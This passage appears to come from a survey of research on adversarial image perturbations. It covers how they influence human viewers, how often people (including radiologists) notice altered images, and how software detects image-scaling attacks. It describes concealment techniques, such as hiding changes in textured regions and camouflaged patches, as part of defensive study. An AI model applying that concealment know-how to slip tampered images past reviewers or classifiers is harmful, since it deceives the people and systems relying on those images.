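A perturbation can influence people, and people can notice it, but either can happen without the other. Experiments on influence therefore don't measure detection.

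Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations designed for machines can mislead people who get only a glimpse of a picture. To make the effect more likely to carry over to people, they computed each perturbation to fool ten networks at once and added a processing step that imitated the blur of the human eye. They deliberately made the changes large enough to see, at up to 32 levels. They point out that the definition of an adversarial example requires it to be meant to cause a mistake but doesn't require it to be imperceptible.

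Thirty-eight people took part. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random black and white patterns that interrupted further visual processing. Participants then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". Because any visible noise might cause mistakes, the researchers also tested the same perturbations flipped upside down, which barely affected the networks. Among people who sorted cats and dogs, 22 of 35 were less accurate with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one, as were 16 of 24 who sorted spiders and snakes and 23 of 32 who sorted broccoli and cabbage.

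*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the size of the effect. Its first experiment has the same design and group sizes, so it probably uses the same data. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the adversarial perturbation than with the flipped one (95% confidence interval).

In another of Elsayed and colleagues' tests, participants had to choose between two wrong labels. The researchers might alter a picture of an airplane to make networks classify it as a dog, then ask participants whether it showed a cat or a dog. More than half the time, participants chose the animal that the perturbation favoured, which is hard to explain by poor image quality alone.

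The short exposure mattered, since Elsayed and colleagues report that people with unlimited time generally still saw the original object. Veerabadran and colleagues found a small effect even without a time limit, with error rates on cats and dogs of 13.5% for the adversarial perturbation and 8.9% for the control. They suggest that these large perturbations may have covered useful parts of the picture.

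Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*, found that adversarial noise did not make people less accurate when they saw each picture for 300 milliseconds. Fourteen people in a brain scanner judged whether each picture was in the same category, animate or inanimate, as the one before. The scans showed small differences in the brain's response to different kinds of noise. However, the task could have missed some mistakes. The adversarial noise was designed to make a network see a gibbon, and half the pictures showed human or animal faces. Anyone who mistook one of those faces for a gibbon would still have correctly classed it as animate.

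Veerabadran and colleagues then looked for an influence from much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 levels, with no time limit. In each of three experiments, about 390 people saw two altered copies of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. The photograph could be of an omelette, in which case neither choice was correct. The experiments differed in what the researchers compared:

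- In one, the photograph did show a cat, and networks found one copy more cat-like and the other less so. People chose the copy that networks favoured 3 to 5 percentage points more often than the 50% expected by chance.
- In another, the photograph showed something else. One copy had a perturbation towards "cat" and the other had the same perturbation flipped left to right. People favoured the unflipped version by 5 to 7 points over chance.
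- In the last, one copy had a perturbation towards "cat" and the other towards a different class, such as "truck". People again favoured the copy that networks would choose by 5 to 7 points, and their answers changed when the researchers asked which copy looked more like a truck.

The last experiment is the most convincing because a habit of choosing the clearer or less damaged copy would produce the same answer to both questions. The effect was small, however. With changes of only 2 levels, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time, while a network not used to create the images did so 85.3% of the time. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.07 for people and 1.5 for the network, where d′ measures sensitivity to the hidden "cat" or "truck" signal, not the ability to spot tampering.

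Even a 52% preference means that the copies were not strictly indistinguishable, although neither differed from the original by more than 2 levels. People could show this preference without being aware of any difference. When they saw one altered image at a time and had to say what it showed, they made few mistakes, even with changes of 16 levels.

The flipped perturbations are further evidence against using pixel norms to measure how distorted an image looks. Flipping a perturbation leaves all of its $L_p$ norms unchanged, but people in a separate control experiment found the images with unflipped perturbations more distorted. Veerabadran and colleagues report that this difference did not account for people's choices in the main experiment.

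None of these three experiments gives a hit rate or a false alarm rate for tampering. Both pictures in every pair were altered, and the researchers asked what the pictures resembled, not whether someone had changed them.

### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone tested whether people can work out how a machine has misclassified an image. In their first experiment, 200 people looked at 48 abstract patterns that a network had labelled as familiar objects. For each pattern, they chose between the network's label and a label from another pattern. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

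Seven other experiments had similar results, including one on photographs with a patch of visible noise in a corner, in which 87% of participants did better than chance. That percentage doesn't measure accuracy. In the first experiment, 98% of participants beat chance, but their answers matched the machine's only 74% of the time. Veerabadran and colleagues also cite a later critique by Dujmović and colleagues, who argued that the agreement between people and machines is weak and depends on the choice of images and the experiment's design.

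People can guess how a machine will label an image without believing the label themselves. Zhou and Firestone compare this to seeing a cloud that looks like a dog but doesn't appear to be one. In one experiment, their instructions didn't mention the machine and asked only "What is this?", with 48 labels to choose from. Still, 90% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance. But the images were abstract patterns, so participants had no true object to mistake for something else.

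The results also provide little evidence about faint perturbations, because nearly all the images had visible changes. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the famous panda picture. If people can decipher visible noise, they might help identify a suspected attack, but they would have to notice the noise first.

### Adversarial examples for people

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, argue that nobody has yet found a true adversarial example for humans. They apply the definition that researchers use for machines. Let $f$ be the classifier, $i$ an image with the correct label $l$, and $t$ any other label. A targeted adversarial example satisfies

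$$f(i) = l, \qquad f(i+\delta) = t, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

For an ordinary network, an attacker can find such a $\delta$ for almost any image and any target, even when $\varepsilon$ is tiny. Wichmann and Geirhos changed each pixel value in a photograph of bananas by at most 1% of its range, or about 2.5 levels, and made a standard network label it a baseball, a power drill or a crocodile. Their "crocodile conjecture" is that no change of that size could make a person see the bananas as a crocodile.

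Wichmann and Geirhos object to treating Elsayed and colleagues' experiment as a counterexample. The viewing conditions were so difficult that people were only about 75% accurate when choosing between two similar options, such as cats and dogs. The pictures were also large enough to extend into the blurrier outer part of the visual field, and the perturbations were about 12 times the size that the conjecture allows. Wichmann and Geirhos accept that the experiment shows an influence on people, but not that people fail in the way networks do. They also note that Zhou and Firestone found that people can anticipate a machine's mistake, which is different from making the mistake themselves.

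Pictures that look like both a cat and a dog do not count as counterexamples either, because the definition has to work for arbitrary images. This would rule out Elsayed and colleagues' dog-like cat.

The experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues come closer to meeting these conditions. Their smallest perturbations were within the conjecture's limit, viewers had unlimited time, and the target classes were often unrelated to the photograph. Viewers showed a slight preference between two copies, which is evidence that people and networks respond to some of the same faint patterns, but they still recognised the original object.

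Wichmann and Geirhos describe a test that could prove them wrong. People would look directly at the altered banana picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and choose between "banana" and "crocodile". The researchers do not specify how often people would have to answer "crocodile", so a small but reliable increase in that answer could lead to another argument about definitions.

They consider true adversarial examples for humans very unlikely, but acknowledge that the question is, strictly speaking, still open. One difficulty is searching for such examples. With a network, software can calculate how each pixel affects the answer and adjust the image accordingly. Software can't do this for human vision, and a person's answers vary from one viewing to the next and depend on what they have just seen.

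## How often people notice altered images

People who have no reason to suspect tampering rarely report it, even when the traces are strong. Once they know what to look for, they find more of the altered images, but they also start to flag clean ones.

### Viewers without a warning

Kelly, Flanery and Chamon (2024), in *Image Scaling Attack Simulation*, asked people to work out why a cat-and-dog classifier was performing badly. They recruited students and staff in computing through university mailing lists and classes, and 78 of the 129 responses met their criteria. Respondents saw the model's design and some of its training photographs. Every photograph contained a scaling attack, such as a picture of a dog with a cat hidden in it.

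Two of the 78 respondents wrote that someone had tampered with the images, and another five mentioned noise. Together they make up 9% of the group, but with so few respondents the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 17%. On average, respondents ranked the training images as the most likely cause, ahead of the training settings and the choice of model, but they gave reasons such as a biased sample, or said that "the dogs had too many cat features". Kelly and colleagues count that last answer as a miss. It may well be one, although the experiments on influence suggest that a person could respond to a hidden cat without recognising it as an alteration.

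After the researchers explained the attack, 38 of the 78 respondents (48.7%) said they had considered an attack earlier, but only two had mentioned one in their written explanations. Some people may have thought of an attack and settled on a more likely cause, while others may have overestimated their earlier suspicion once they knew the answer. The written explanations are better evidence because respondents gave them before they learned of the attack.

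People probably noticed the alterations more often in this study than they would in practice, because the researchers paired contrasting pictures and deliberately exaggerated the artefacts. They also gave respondents a story in which something was wrong and the images were a possible cause, a stronger hint than someone browsing a dataset would get. No group saw only clean photographs, so it is unclear how many people would have blamed noise even when there was none.

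Most of the respondents were students, with an average of about three years of computer science and less than five months of industry experience, so the result may not hold for professionals who check data. The exact make-up of the group is also uncertain. Kelly and colleagues report that 92.13% had some college education, 7.09% had a bachelor's degree and one person had a doctorate. Those figures fit 127 people (117, 9 and 1), not 78, so they probably include most of the people the researchers excluded.

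In their 2020 work on scaling attacks, Quiring and colleagues instead asked people what they saw in the picture. The 36 participants, who came from various professions, looked at three attack images for each of five ranges of scaling ratio, from 2 up to 10. They chose one or more of three labels: the source, the target and something unrelated. The researchers counted an attack as successful if a participant chose only the source.

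At ratios above 5, most attack images for OpenCV and TensorFlow passed this test. At lower ratios, participants recognised the hidden target more often. They always recognised it in attack images made for Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling, which skip no pixels. These results agree with the PSNR measurements for the same libraries.

The test measures whether people recognise the hidden picture, not whether they notice that someone has altered the image. A participant who saw a grid of odd dots but could not make out a cat would count as deceived. The list of labels included the name of the target, which gave participants a hint. Every picture was an attack image, so the study has no false alarm rate.

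The researchers then showed participants attack images designed to survive a defence. The defence replaces each pixel that the shrinking software will read with the median of the pixels around it, so an attacker has to alter many of those neighbours too. Participants identified the target in the vast majority of these images.

### Warned viewers and scaling attacks

Kelly and colleagues went on to explain scaling attacks to their respondents, including the dots that the attacks leave behind. They then showed seven new images, three attacked and four clean, and asked which ones were attacked. On average, respondents picked each attacked image 57.3% of the time and each clean one 37.1% of the time. Treating these as a hit rate and a false alarm rate gives

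$$d' = z(0.573) - z(0.371) \approx 0.18 - (-0.33) = 0.51$$

An observer with a d′ of 0.51 who saw an attacked and a clean image together would pick the attacked one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The respondents therefore had only a limited ability to find the attacks. They ticked an average of 3.2 images each, and nearly half of those were clean. In a collection where attacks are rare, they would flag far more clean images than attacked ones.

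This d′ is a rough estimate. It comes from averages pooled over all respondents, which makes the group look less perceptive than its typical member if some people ticked freely and others cautiously. With only seven images, one odd-looking clean photograph could also change the result noticeably. The percentages don't fit 78 respondents but exactly fit 64, with 110 correct choices out of 192 and 95 false alarms out of 256, so some respondents may have skipped the quiz.

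About 22% of respondents already knew of scaling attacks or similar ones. They marked fewer of the attacked images as attacked than people who had only just learned about the attacks, but they also marked fewer of the clean ones. The newcomers may have been more willing to call an image attacked without being better at spotting the traces. The group with prior knowledge was also small, about 17 people if all 78 respondents are counted.

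Kelly and colleagues suggest that attacks would be harder to spot if the source and target had similar colours. They did not test this, but it is plausible because a target that resembles the source requires smaller changes. Quiring and colleagues have some indirect evidence from their attacks on area scaling. When they chose the best-matching source for each target, the average PSNR rose from 8.6 to 16 dB for one attack and from 6.7 to 12 dB for the other, but the target was still visible in every image. Area scaling is unusually hard to attack, so careful matching might make more difference against a weaker scaling method.

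### Warned viewers and small perturbations

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, a paper mainly about making classifiers more robust, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) surveyed people to measure how detection changes with the size of a perturbation. They recruited 330 people through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and showed each person 50 pictures of birds at 224×224 pixels. Participants first saw two example pairs, each with a clean image and an altered one. The alteration was heavy in one pair and so slight in the other that it might be hard to see. Participants then judged each picture separately as altered or not.

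Redgrave and Czajka capped the change to any pixel value at 1, 2, 4 or 8 levels out of 255. Participants almost always missed the alterations at 1 level and also did poorly at 2. They flagged a majority of the altered images at 4 levels and more than 80% at 8. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that an alteration of 8 levels, the usual cap in research on adversarial examples, may be too easy to notice to count as a successful attack.

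The paper also plots the false alarm rate, which is how often people flagged clean images, but its discussion omits it. A hit rate of 80% corresponds to a d′ of about 2.1 if the false alarm rate is 10%, but only 0.8 if it is 50%. The false alarm rate was probably low, because people almost never flagged images with tiny changes and so are unlikely to have flagged many clean ones. The high hit rate at 8 levels therefore seems to reflect a real ability to see the changes.

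The survey task was easier than it would be in everyday use because participants could compare a picture with another version they had seen a few moments earlier. The 50 pictures were ten photographs, each in one clean version and four altered ones, so four in five were altered, far more than anyone would expect to see outside an experiment.

Other recent studies found much lower rates at the same cap. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) describes noise people could add to their photographs to stop image generators from learning to imitate them. Volunteers who tried to identify the altered face pictures were right 60.8% of the time with a cap of 8 levels, and did no better than chance with a cap of 4. If guessing would give 50%, an accuracy of 60.8% corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.4 if people compared two pictures, or about 0.55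 if they judged them one at a time.

The attack in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) makes vision-language models describe a different picture from the one a person sees. In its user study, warned viewers judged 50 images, half of them altered. They flagged 42% when each pixel value could change by at most 16 levels, and 27.4% when the limit was 8.

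| Study | Measure | Cap of 4 levels | Cap of 8 levels | Cap of 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka, birds | Share of altered images flagged | more than half | over 80% | not tested |
| *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization*, faces | Share of answers correct | chance | 60.8% | not given |
| *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, photographs | Share of altered images flagged | not given | 27.4% | 42% |

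In each study, people did better as the changes grew, but the cap alone is a poor guide to how often people will notice a new attack. The 2026 study found that detection varied widely between attack methods. This may be partly because a cap limits only the largest change. Five methods in that study had the same cap of 16 levels, but their root-mean-square changes ranged from about 9 to 16 levels, converted from the distances in the paper. The pattern of the noise also matters, as do the pictures and the procedure, which differed between the studies, and the table can't separate these causes.

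### Larger edits without an original

Some attacks recolour parts of a picture, or redraw it with an image generator, without trying to keep the pixel changes small. They aim for a result that looks natural to someone who has never seen the original. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six such attacks on 346 people. Each person rated 50 clean photographs and 50 altered ones from a single attack, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The pictures appeared one at a time, and the altered ones were not necessarily versions of the clean ones.

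For all six attacks, people rated the altered pictures as clearly less real than the clean ones. The average ratings differed by 1.1 to 2.7 points, depending on the attack. For the least obvious attack, which subtly sharpened edges and distorted backgrounds, clean pictures averaged 0.59 and altered ones −0.52. For the most obvious, which often recoloured the whole picture, the averages were 1.03 and −1.69.

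Fazlija and colleagues also object to the usual argument that a change is invisible because a study found no significant difference. The study may simply have had too few participants to find one. They say researchers should instead use an equivalence test, which means deciding in advance how small a difference counts as negligible and then showing that the real difference is smaller. They set the limit at 0.2 points on their scale, and none of the six attacks came close to passing. The same objection applies to the face study, where chance performance with a cap of 4 levels does not by itself prove that the noise was invisible.

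The study's results probably overstate how often ordinary viewers would notice altered images. Before the main task, participants had to pick out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs, and more than a hundred people failed. The ratings therefore come from people who had shown they could spot an edit. The attacks also had to fool a classifier trained to resist small perturbations, which may have required more obvious changes. The least obvious attack fooled this classifier in 8% of attempts, and the most obvious in 92%.

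Subtle edits also made people less sure about clean pictures. Clean pictures had average ratings of about 0.9 to 1.0 in the groups that saw four of the attacks, but 0.59 and 0.72 in the groups that saw the two attacks with the smallest gaps. Those two groups also took longer, averaging about 23 minutes compared with 18 or 19 for most of the others. An attack can therefore make a reviewer's job harder even when the reviewer catches many of the altered images.

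Automatic scores were a poor substitute for people's ratings. A combined ranking based on standard image-quality measures put the attack people found most obvious first for realism. GPT-4o, an older vision-language model, did better as a rough check. It rated 96% of the clean pictures as real and gave negative ratings to most of the altered pictures from five of the attacks, but to only 29% of those from the least obvious attack.

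### Viewers with the original beside the altered image

Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, tested whether busy areas of a picture can hide a perturbation. They altered each of 80 photographs in two ways, so that a network would give both versions the same wrong label with at least 99% confidence. A standard attack spread its changes over the whole picture. The other attack changed only areas where the shades of grey already varied a good deal, such as foliage or textured cloth.

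Thirty-five people saw 240 pairs of pictures for five seconds each. One picture in each pair was the original, and the other was an exact copy, a version altered by the standard attack, or a version altered by the hidden attack. Participants had to say whether the two were identical or different.

Participants almost always called exact copies identical. They noticed a difference more than half the time with the standard attack and less than half the time with the hidden attack. This gap was very large relative to the variation among participants, at about 2.3 standard deviations. Because both attacks used the same photographs and aimed at the same wrong label, the gap is good evidence that the location of the changes affects how often people see them.

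Göpfert and colleagues' own statistical test shows that participants called an original and its hidden alteration identical less often than they did two images that really were identical. Some people therefore saw some of the changes, even in five seconds, so the researchers go too far when they conclude that people did not perceive the hidden alterations as different from the originals. They also set no effective limit on the size of the changes, so their results cannot be compared directly with those of the surveys that capped changes at 4 or 8 levels.

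*IAP* (2025) describes a more recent attack that uses a similar idea to conceal an adversarial patch, a change confined to one small area of a picture. Both the location and the changes are chosen so that people are less likely to notice them. In the paper's user study, 28 people with a background in machine learning looked at 20 pairs of pictures, each with one clean and one altered version. They identified the altered version in 94.5% of pairs with an ordinary patch, but in only 4.2% of pairs with the concealed one.

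The 4.2% can't be compared with the 50% expected from guessing between left and right, because participants could also answer that both pictures looked clean or that both looked altered. The low figure shows that they rarely felt sure enough to pick a side, but it doesn't show whether they would have beaten chance if forced to choose. The contrast with the ordinary patch is more informative, since the same people with the same options nearly always found that one.

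### Radiologists and altered mammograms

Experts might notice alterations that other people miss. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) asked five breast radiologists to pick out altered mammograms. The researchers had used a generative adversarial network, a type of image generator, to add signs of cancer to healthy scans or remove them from scans of patients with cancer. The altered scans changed a diagnostic model's answer in 69.1% of the cases it had originally classified correctly.

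These alterations change what the picture shows, unlike the faint perturbations in the earlier studies. The radiologists judged whether each scan was real and did not make a diagnosis. They saw no originals for comparison and could answer "unsure".

The radiologists first looked at 100 scans that they knew were real. They then judged whether another 100 were real, without being told that all of them were. Being asked the question was enough to make some of the radiologists doubt real scans. Two of them recognised about 90% as real, but the other three recognised only 53% to 60%.

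The radiologists then judged 436 scans, half of them altered, and found between 29% and 71% of the altered ones. After studying 100 training examples, each showing a real scan, its altered version and the difference between the two, they judged 440 new scans. The table shows their results before and after this training, with "unsure" answers about real scans counted as false alarms. This may make d′ somewhat too low, especially for the first reader's second test.

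| Years of experience | Altered scans found, before and after | Real scans not recognised as real, before and after | d′, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29%, 30% | 6%, 15% | 1.0, 0.5 |
| 13 | 51%, 65% | 35%, 51% | 0.4, 0.4 |
| 12 | 35%, 51% | 0%, 3% | over 2, 1.9 |
| 7 | 71%, 70% | 6%, 5% | 2.1, 2.2 |
| Less than 1 | 44%, 27% | 39%, 35% | 0.1, −0.2 |

Ranking the radiologists by hit rate alone would be misleading. The radiologist with 12 years of experience found only 35% of the altered scans at first but almost never doubted a real one. The colleague with 13 years found 51% but also failed to recognise 35% of the real scans as real, so they were much worse at telling the two apart.

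Zhou and colleagues write that the training showed promise, because two of the radiologists found significantly more altered scans afterwards. But both also doubted more of the real scans, and d′ did not clearly improve for anyone. The training seems to have increased these two radiologists' suspicion more than their skill. Other training might work better, since these radiologists studied the examples alone, with no explanation of what to look for.

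Radiologists who spent longer on each scan did not always get better results. Before the training, the radiologist with seven years of experience took about seven seconds per scan and found more of the altered scans than anyone else. The least experienced radiologist took about 19 seconds per scan and did barely better than chance.

Two of the radiologists also judged smaller versions of the scans, 1024×832 pixels instead of 1728×1408. Before training, their d′ was higher on the smaller scans, about 1.8 compared with 1.0 for one radiologist and 0.9 compared with 0.4 for the other. The researchers generated the altered scans separately at each size, so the smaller forgeries may have been less convincing, and the result doesn't show that tampering is easier to notice in smaller images. Both sizes were smaller than the original mammograms, which measured up to 4096×3328 pixels, so radiologists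 viewing full-size scans might have found different clues.

### What changes the rate

A warning makes people more likely to flag an image, but there is only weak evidence that it helps them tell altered images from clean ones. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, 9% of respondents mentioned tampering or noise before the explanation, and respondents picked 57% of the attacked images afterwards. The first figure comes from open answers about a faulty classifier and the second from a quiz about attacks, so they measure different things. To measure the effect of a warning, researchers would have to give warned and unwarned groups the same task, with clean images included.

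Having the original for comparison seems to help mainly by preventing false alarms. People in the study by Göpfert and colleagues almost never reported a difference between identical pictures, whereas respondents to the scaling-attack quiz, who had no original, picked 37% of the clean images as altered. None of these studies showed people the same altered images both with and without the original, so the size of the benefit is unknown. A reviewer who has a trusted original can compare the files with software instead of relying on eyesight.

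The evidence is firmer that the size of the change and the smoothness of the picture affect detection. When Redgrave and Czajka made larger changes to the same photographs, detection rose from almost nothing to more than 80%. Göpfert and colleagues also used the same photographs and moved the changes away from smooth areas. A reviewer who has time to inspect only part of a picture would therefore do well to look at skies, walls and other plain surfaces. Finding nothing there would not show that the picture is unaltered, because an attacker may have avoided those areas.

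It is unclear whether expertise helps people notice altered images. The radiologists' results varied widely and did not follow their years of experience. No untrained group judged the same mammograms, so the study cannot show whether medical knowledge helped them. The participants in the patch study knew about machine learning, and most were familiar with adversarial examples, yet they rarely identified the concealed patch. Knowing about an attack is different from having practised spotting it, and these studies offer little evidence about people with long practice.

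Viewing size probably matters a good deal, but none of the studies tested it by showing the same altered file at several sizes. On an ordinary desktop monitor with 96 pixels per inch, viewed from 60 centimetres, one pixel covers about 1.5 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree). On a phone with 460 pixels per inch, held at 30 centimetres, it covers about 0.6. Normal eyesight can separate details about one arcminute apart, so single-pixel dots that stand out on the monitor may blend into their surroundings on the phone. The phone would usually also shrink a large picture, which could hide the dots or bring out the target. Anyone checking a file by eye should view it at full size, with one image pixel for each screen pixel, and then zoom in.

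## Software that detects image-scaling attacks

A program can shrink the image and inspect the result, while a person who looks at the full-size file normally sees only the source image. If the program knows the shrinking method and the output size, it can also calculate which pixels an attacker would have had to change. Both advantages help most against a static attacker who replaces the whole picture. In a 2023 comparison of detectors, Quiring and colleagues divide the methods into spatial methods, which compare pixel values, and frequency methods, which look for peaks in the image's spectrum.

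### Shrinking the image and enlarging it again

The most direct spatial method shrinks the suspect image exactly as the protected system would, enlarges the result to the original size and compares it with the original image. A clean photograph loses some fine detail but remains the same picture, while an attack image becomes an enlarged copy of the target. The method enlarges the image before comparing because some similarity measures require both images to be the same size, and Quiring and colleagues got better results that way in preliminary tests.

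Xiao and colleagues proposed this method in 2019, with two ways to compare the images. Both begin by converting the images to grey. The *histogram* check counts the pixels at each of the 256 grey levels, so each image becomes a list of 256 numbers. With $h_g$ for the count at level $g$ in the file and $h'_g$ for the count in the re-enlarged image, the check computes their cosine similarity:

$$s = \frac{\sum_g h_g h'_g}{\sqrt{\sum_g h_g^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_g h_g'^2}}$$

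Identical histograms score 1, and a low score suggests an attack. In Xiao and colleagues' example, an unaltered picture of a sheep scored 0.96 and the version with a hidden wolf scored 0.50. But a histogram doesn't record where the pixels are, so a photograph and an upside-down copy of it have the same histogram.

The *colour-scattering* check is meant to make up for this. For each grey level, it calculates the pixels' average distance from the centre of the image, then compares the two lists of distances in the same way.

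Xiao and colleagues concluded from plots of the scores that both checks work in most cases, but they did not report a hit rate at a fixed false alarm rate. Quiring and Rieck reported one for faint overlays. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the histogram check caught 94.5% of the attack images and colour scattering caught 48.2%. Quiring and Rieck used enlarged 32×32-pixel pictures, which probably made detection easier than it would be with real photographs. These pictures lack fine detail, so clean ones change very little when software shrinks and re-enlarges them, and they score close to 1.

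Colour scattering may do worse because two unrelated pictures can have similar average distances between the pixels of each grey level and the centre. If the pixels of one grey level are spread evenly over a square image, that average is about 38% of the image's width, whatever the image shows. Many shades in an ordinary photograph are spread fairly widely, so their averages can be close to this figure.

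A program can also compare the two images pixel by pixel and report the PSNR. If the source and target are unrelated pictures with the same average brightness and a standard deviation of 56 levels each, the mean squared error (MSE) between them is 2 × 56², or 6,272, which gives a PSNR of 10.2 dB. Clean photographs usually have a much higher PSNR. In *Decamouflage*, the MSE between 1,000 clean images and their re-enlarged copies averaged 218.6, which corresponds to 24.7 dB.

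### Filtering the image

*Decamouflage* also tried to reveal the hidden picture with a *minimum filter*, which replaces each pixel with the darkest value in a small window around it. If the attacker's dots are darker than their surroundings, the filter spreads them over neighbouring pixels and the hidden picture begins to appear. The program then compares the filtered image with the unfiltered one.

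A minimum filter also changes clean photographs, because it darkens every edge and fine texture. *Decamouflage* reported an average MSE of 1,952 for clean images after filtering, about nine times the figure for shrinking and re-enlarging. This makes clean images harder to distinguish from attack images.

Quiring and colleagues avoid much of this damage by changing only the pixels that the shrinking software reads. At a ratio of 4 with nearest-neighbour scaling, the attacker leaves 15 of every 16 pixels unchanged, and these still show the source image. The program uses them to repair the suspect pixels, then compares the repaired image with the file it was given, and a large difference suggests an attack.

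They used two repair filters from their earlier work on preventing attacks:

- The *selective median filter* places a window around each suspect pixel, twice as wide and twice as high as the scaling ratio. At a ratio of 4, the window is 8×8 pixels. The filter ignores any other suspect pixels in the window and takes the median of the rest.
- The *selective random filter* copies one pixel from the window at random. It is faster but leaves a noisier image.

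If the filter restores every pixel the attacker changed in the 896×896 example, the PSNR between the file and the repaired image is again 20.2 dB. For a clean photograph whose pixels differ from the local median by about 10 levels, the same repair gives a PSNR of 40.2 dB.

These two cases are easy to tell apart, but PSNR also depends on the scaling ratio. At a ratio of 8, the attack image would have a PSNR of 26.2 dB. A clean photograph of gravel might have a PSNR of only 22.1 dB at a ratio of 2, if repairing a pixel changed it by 40 levels on average. Any single PSNR threshold that flagged the attack would therefore also flag the gravel. SSIM, which compares local structure, worked better for this method.

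### Using repair filters and area scaling for prevention

A repair filter can also stop an attack if the system passes the repaired image to the model. In the group's 2020 tests, no static attack achieved its target after either filter was applied. The classifier gave the source image's original label for at least 99.6% of attack images after median filtering, and for 88% to 98% after random filtering. The median filter had almost no effect on the labels of clean images. Its running time grows with the square of the scaling ratio, but both filters took far less time than the classifier.

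Area scaling prevents attacks without finding or repairing individual pixels. It gives all the pixels in a block equal weight, so the attacker's dots have little influence. In the 896×896 example, each output pixel is the average of 16 input pixels, one of which has changed by 100 levels, so the average changes by only 100/16, or about 6 levels.

A faint trace of the target image therefore remains after area scaling. In the 2020 tests, this trace was too weak for the classifier to recognise the target, but the classifier sometimes also failed to recognise the source image. Area scaling can also blur details that a model needs, and it takes longer than nearest-neighbour scaling because it reads every pixel.

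A repair filter becomes a detector only when the program compares the image before and after the repair.

### Looking for peaks in the spectrum

*Decamouflage* introduced a method that counts bright spots in an image's frequency spectrum. The program computes the spectrum, discards everything beyond a chosen distance from the centre, converts the rest to black and white, and counts the spots. A typical clean image has one, at the centre, so the program flags any image with two or more. It takes about 3 milliseconds per image on an ordinary desktop computer and does not need the output size.

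Ordinary objects can also produce extra peaks. Quiring and colleagues give the example of an unaltered photograph of a car whose radiator grille has evenly spaced bars. A peak counter could mistake the photograph for an attack. Their own frequency methods reduce this risk by checking only where an attack must leave peaks.

To see why the positions are predictable, consider a single row of $m$ pixels that the software shrinks to $m'$ pixels. With nearest-neighbour scaling and a whole-number ratio $\beta = m/m'$, it reads one pixel in every $\beta$. Mark each pixel that it reads with a 1 and the others with a 0. The strength of the wave that repeats $u$ times along the row is the size of

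$$F(u) = \sum_{l=0}^{m'-1} e^{-2\pi i\, u l \beta / m} = \sum_{l=0}^{m'-1} e^{-2\pi i\, u l / m'}$$

If $u$ is a multiple of $m'$, every term equals 1 and the sum is $m'$. For any other whole number $u$, the terms cancel and the sum is zero. This is why the peaks from an attack on a 224-pixel system lie 224 steps apart. The attacker's dots vary in strength, which blurs each peak somewhat but doesn't move it. The paper adapts a formula that forensic researchers use for the grid of 8×8-pixel blocks that JPEG compression leaves in a picture.

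The *peak-spectrum* method measures how strong the spectrum is at the predicted positions:

1. Compute the spectrum on a logarithmic scale, so that weak waves remain visible.
2. Take a small square around each predicted position, extending five steps in each direction. Leave out the centre of the spectrum.
3. Average the values in all the squares.
4. Find what percentage of the whole spectrum is weaker than this average. A high percentage suggests an attack.

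The last step ranks the squares against the rest of the same image, because photographs differ in how much fine detail they contain. A picture of grass has more than a picture of fog, so its spectrum is stronger almost everywhere away from the centre.

The *peak-distance* method measures the position of the peaks instead of their strength. It divides the spectrum into sections, one around each predicted position, and again leaves out the centre. In each section it finds the strongest point and measures its distance from the predicted position. A small average distance suggests an attack. The spectrum of a clean photograph generally weakens away from the centre, so the strongest point in a section is likely to lie near the edge facing the centre, far from where an attack would put it. In the 896×896 example, a full section is 224 steps wide, so its nearest edge is 112 steps from the predicted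 position.

### The 2023 comparison

Quiring and colleagues tested these methods on photographs from ImageNet, a large and varied collection of labelled images. They paired 1,000 source images with unrelated targets and varied the scaling ratio, keeping the output at 224×224 pixels. The attacks targeted seven combinations of scaling algorithm and software library: nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling in both OpenCV and TensorFlow, and nearest-neighbour scaling in Pillow.

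The researchers kept only attack images that produced the target and still resembled the source. Some combinations were harder to attack than others, so they used 585 attack images for each one to keep the numbers equal. They added 585 clean photographs. They used half of the images to set the 1% thresholds and the other half to test them.

The table gives averages over the seven combinations. The hit rates follow from the accuracies and false alarm rates, because the test used equal numbers of attack and clean images.

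| Method | Accuracy | False alarm rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak distance | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Peak spectrum | 99.9% | 0% | 99.8% |
| Median repair, SSIM | 99.8% | 0.05% | 99.7% |
| Shrink and enlarge, histogram | 98.9% | 0.5% | 98.2% |
| Shrink and enlarge, PSNR or MSE | 98.5% | 0.5% | 97.6% |
| Random repair, SSIM | 98.5% | 0.6% | 97.7% |
| Median repair, PSNR | 94.3% | 1.1% | 89.7% |
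| Minimum filter, SSIM | 85.2% | 1.7% | 72.0% |
| Random repair, PSNR | 81.5% | 1.2% | 64.2% |
| Peak counting, threshold set from the data | 76.7% | 1.3% | 54.8% |
| Shrink and enlarge, SSIM | 76.2% | 1.5% | 53.9% |
| Minimum filter, MSE | 64.7% | 1.6% | 30.9% |
| Shrink and enlarge, colour scattering | 55.9% | 0.8% | 12.6% |
| Peak counting, original threshold | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |

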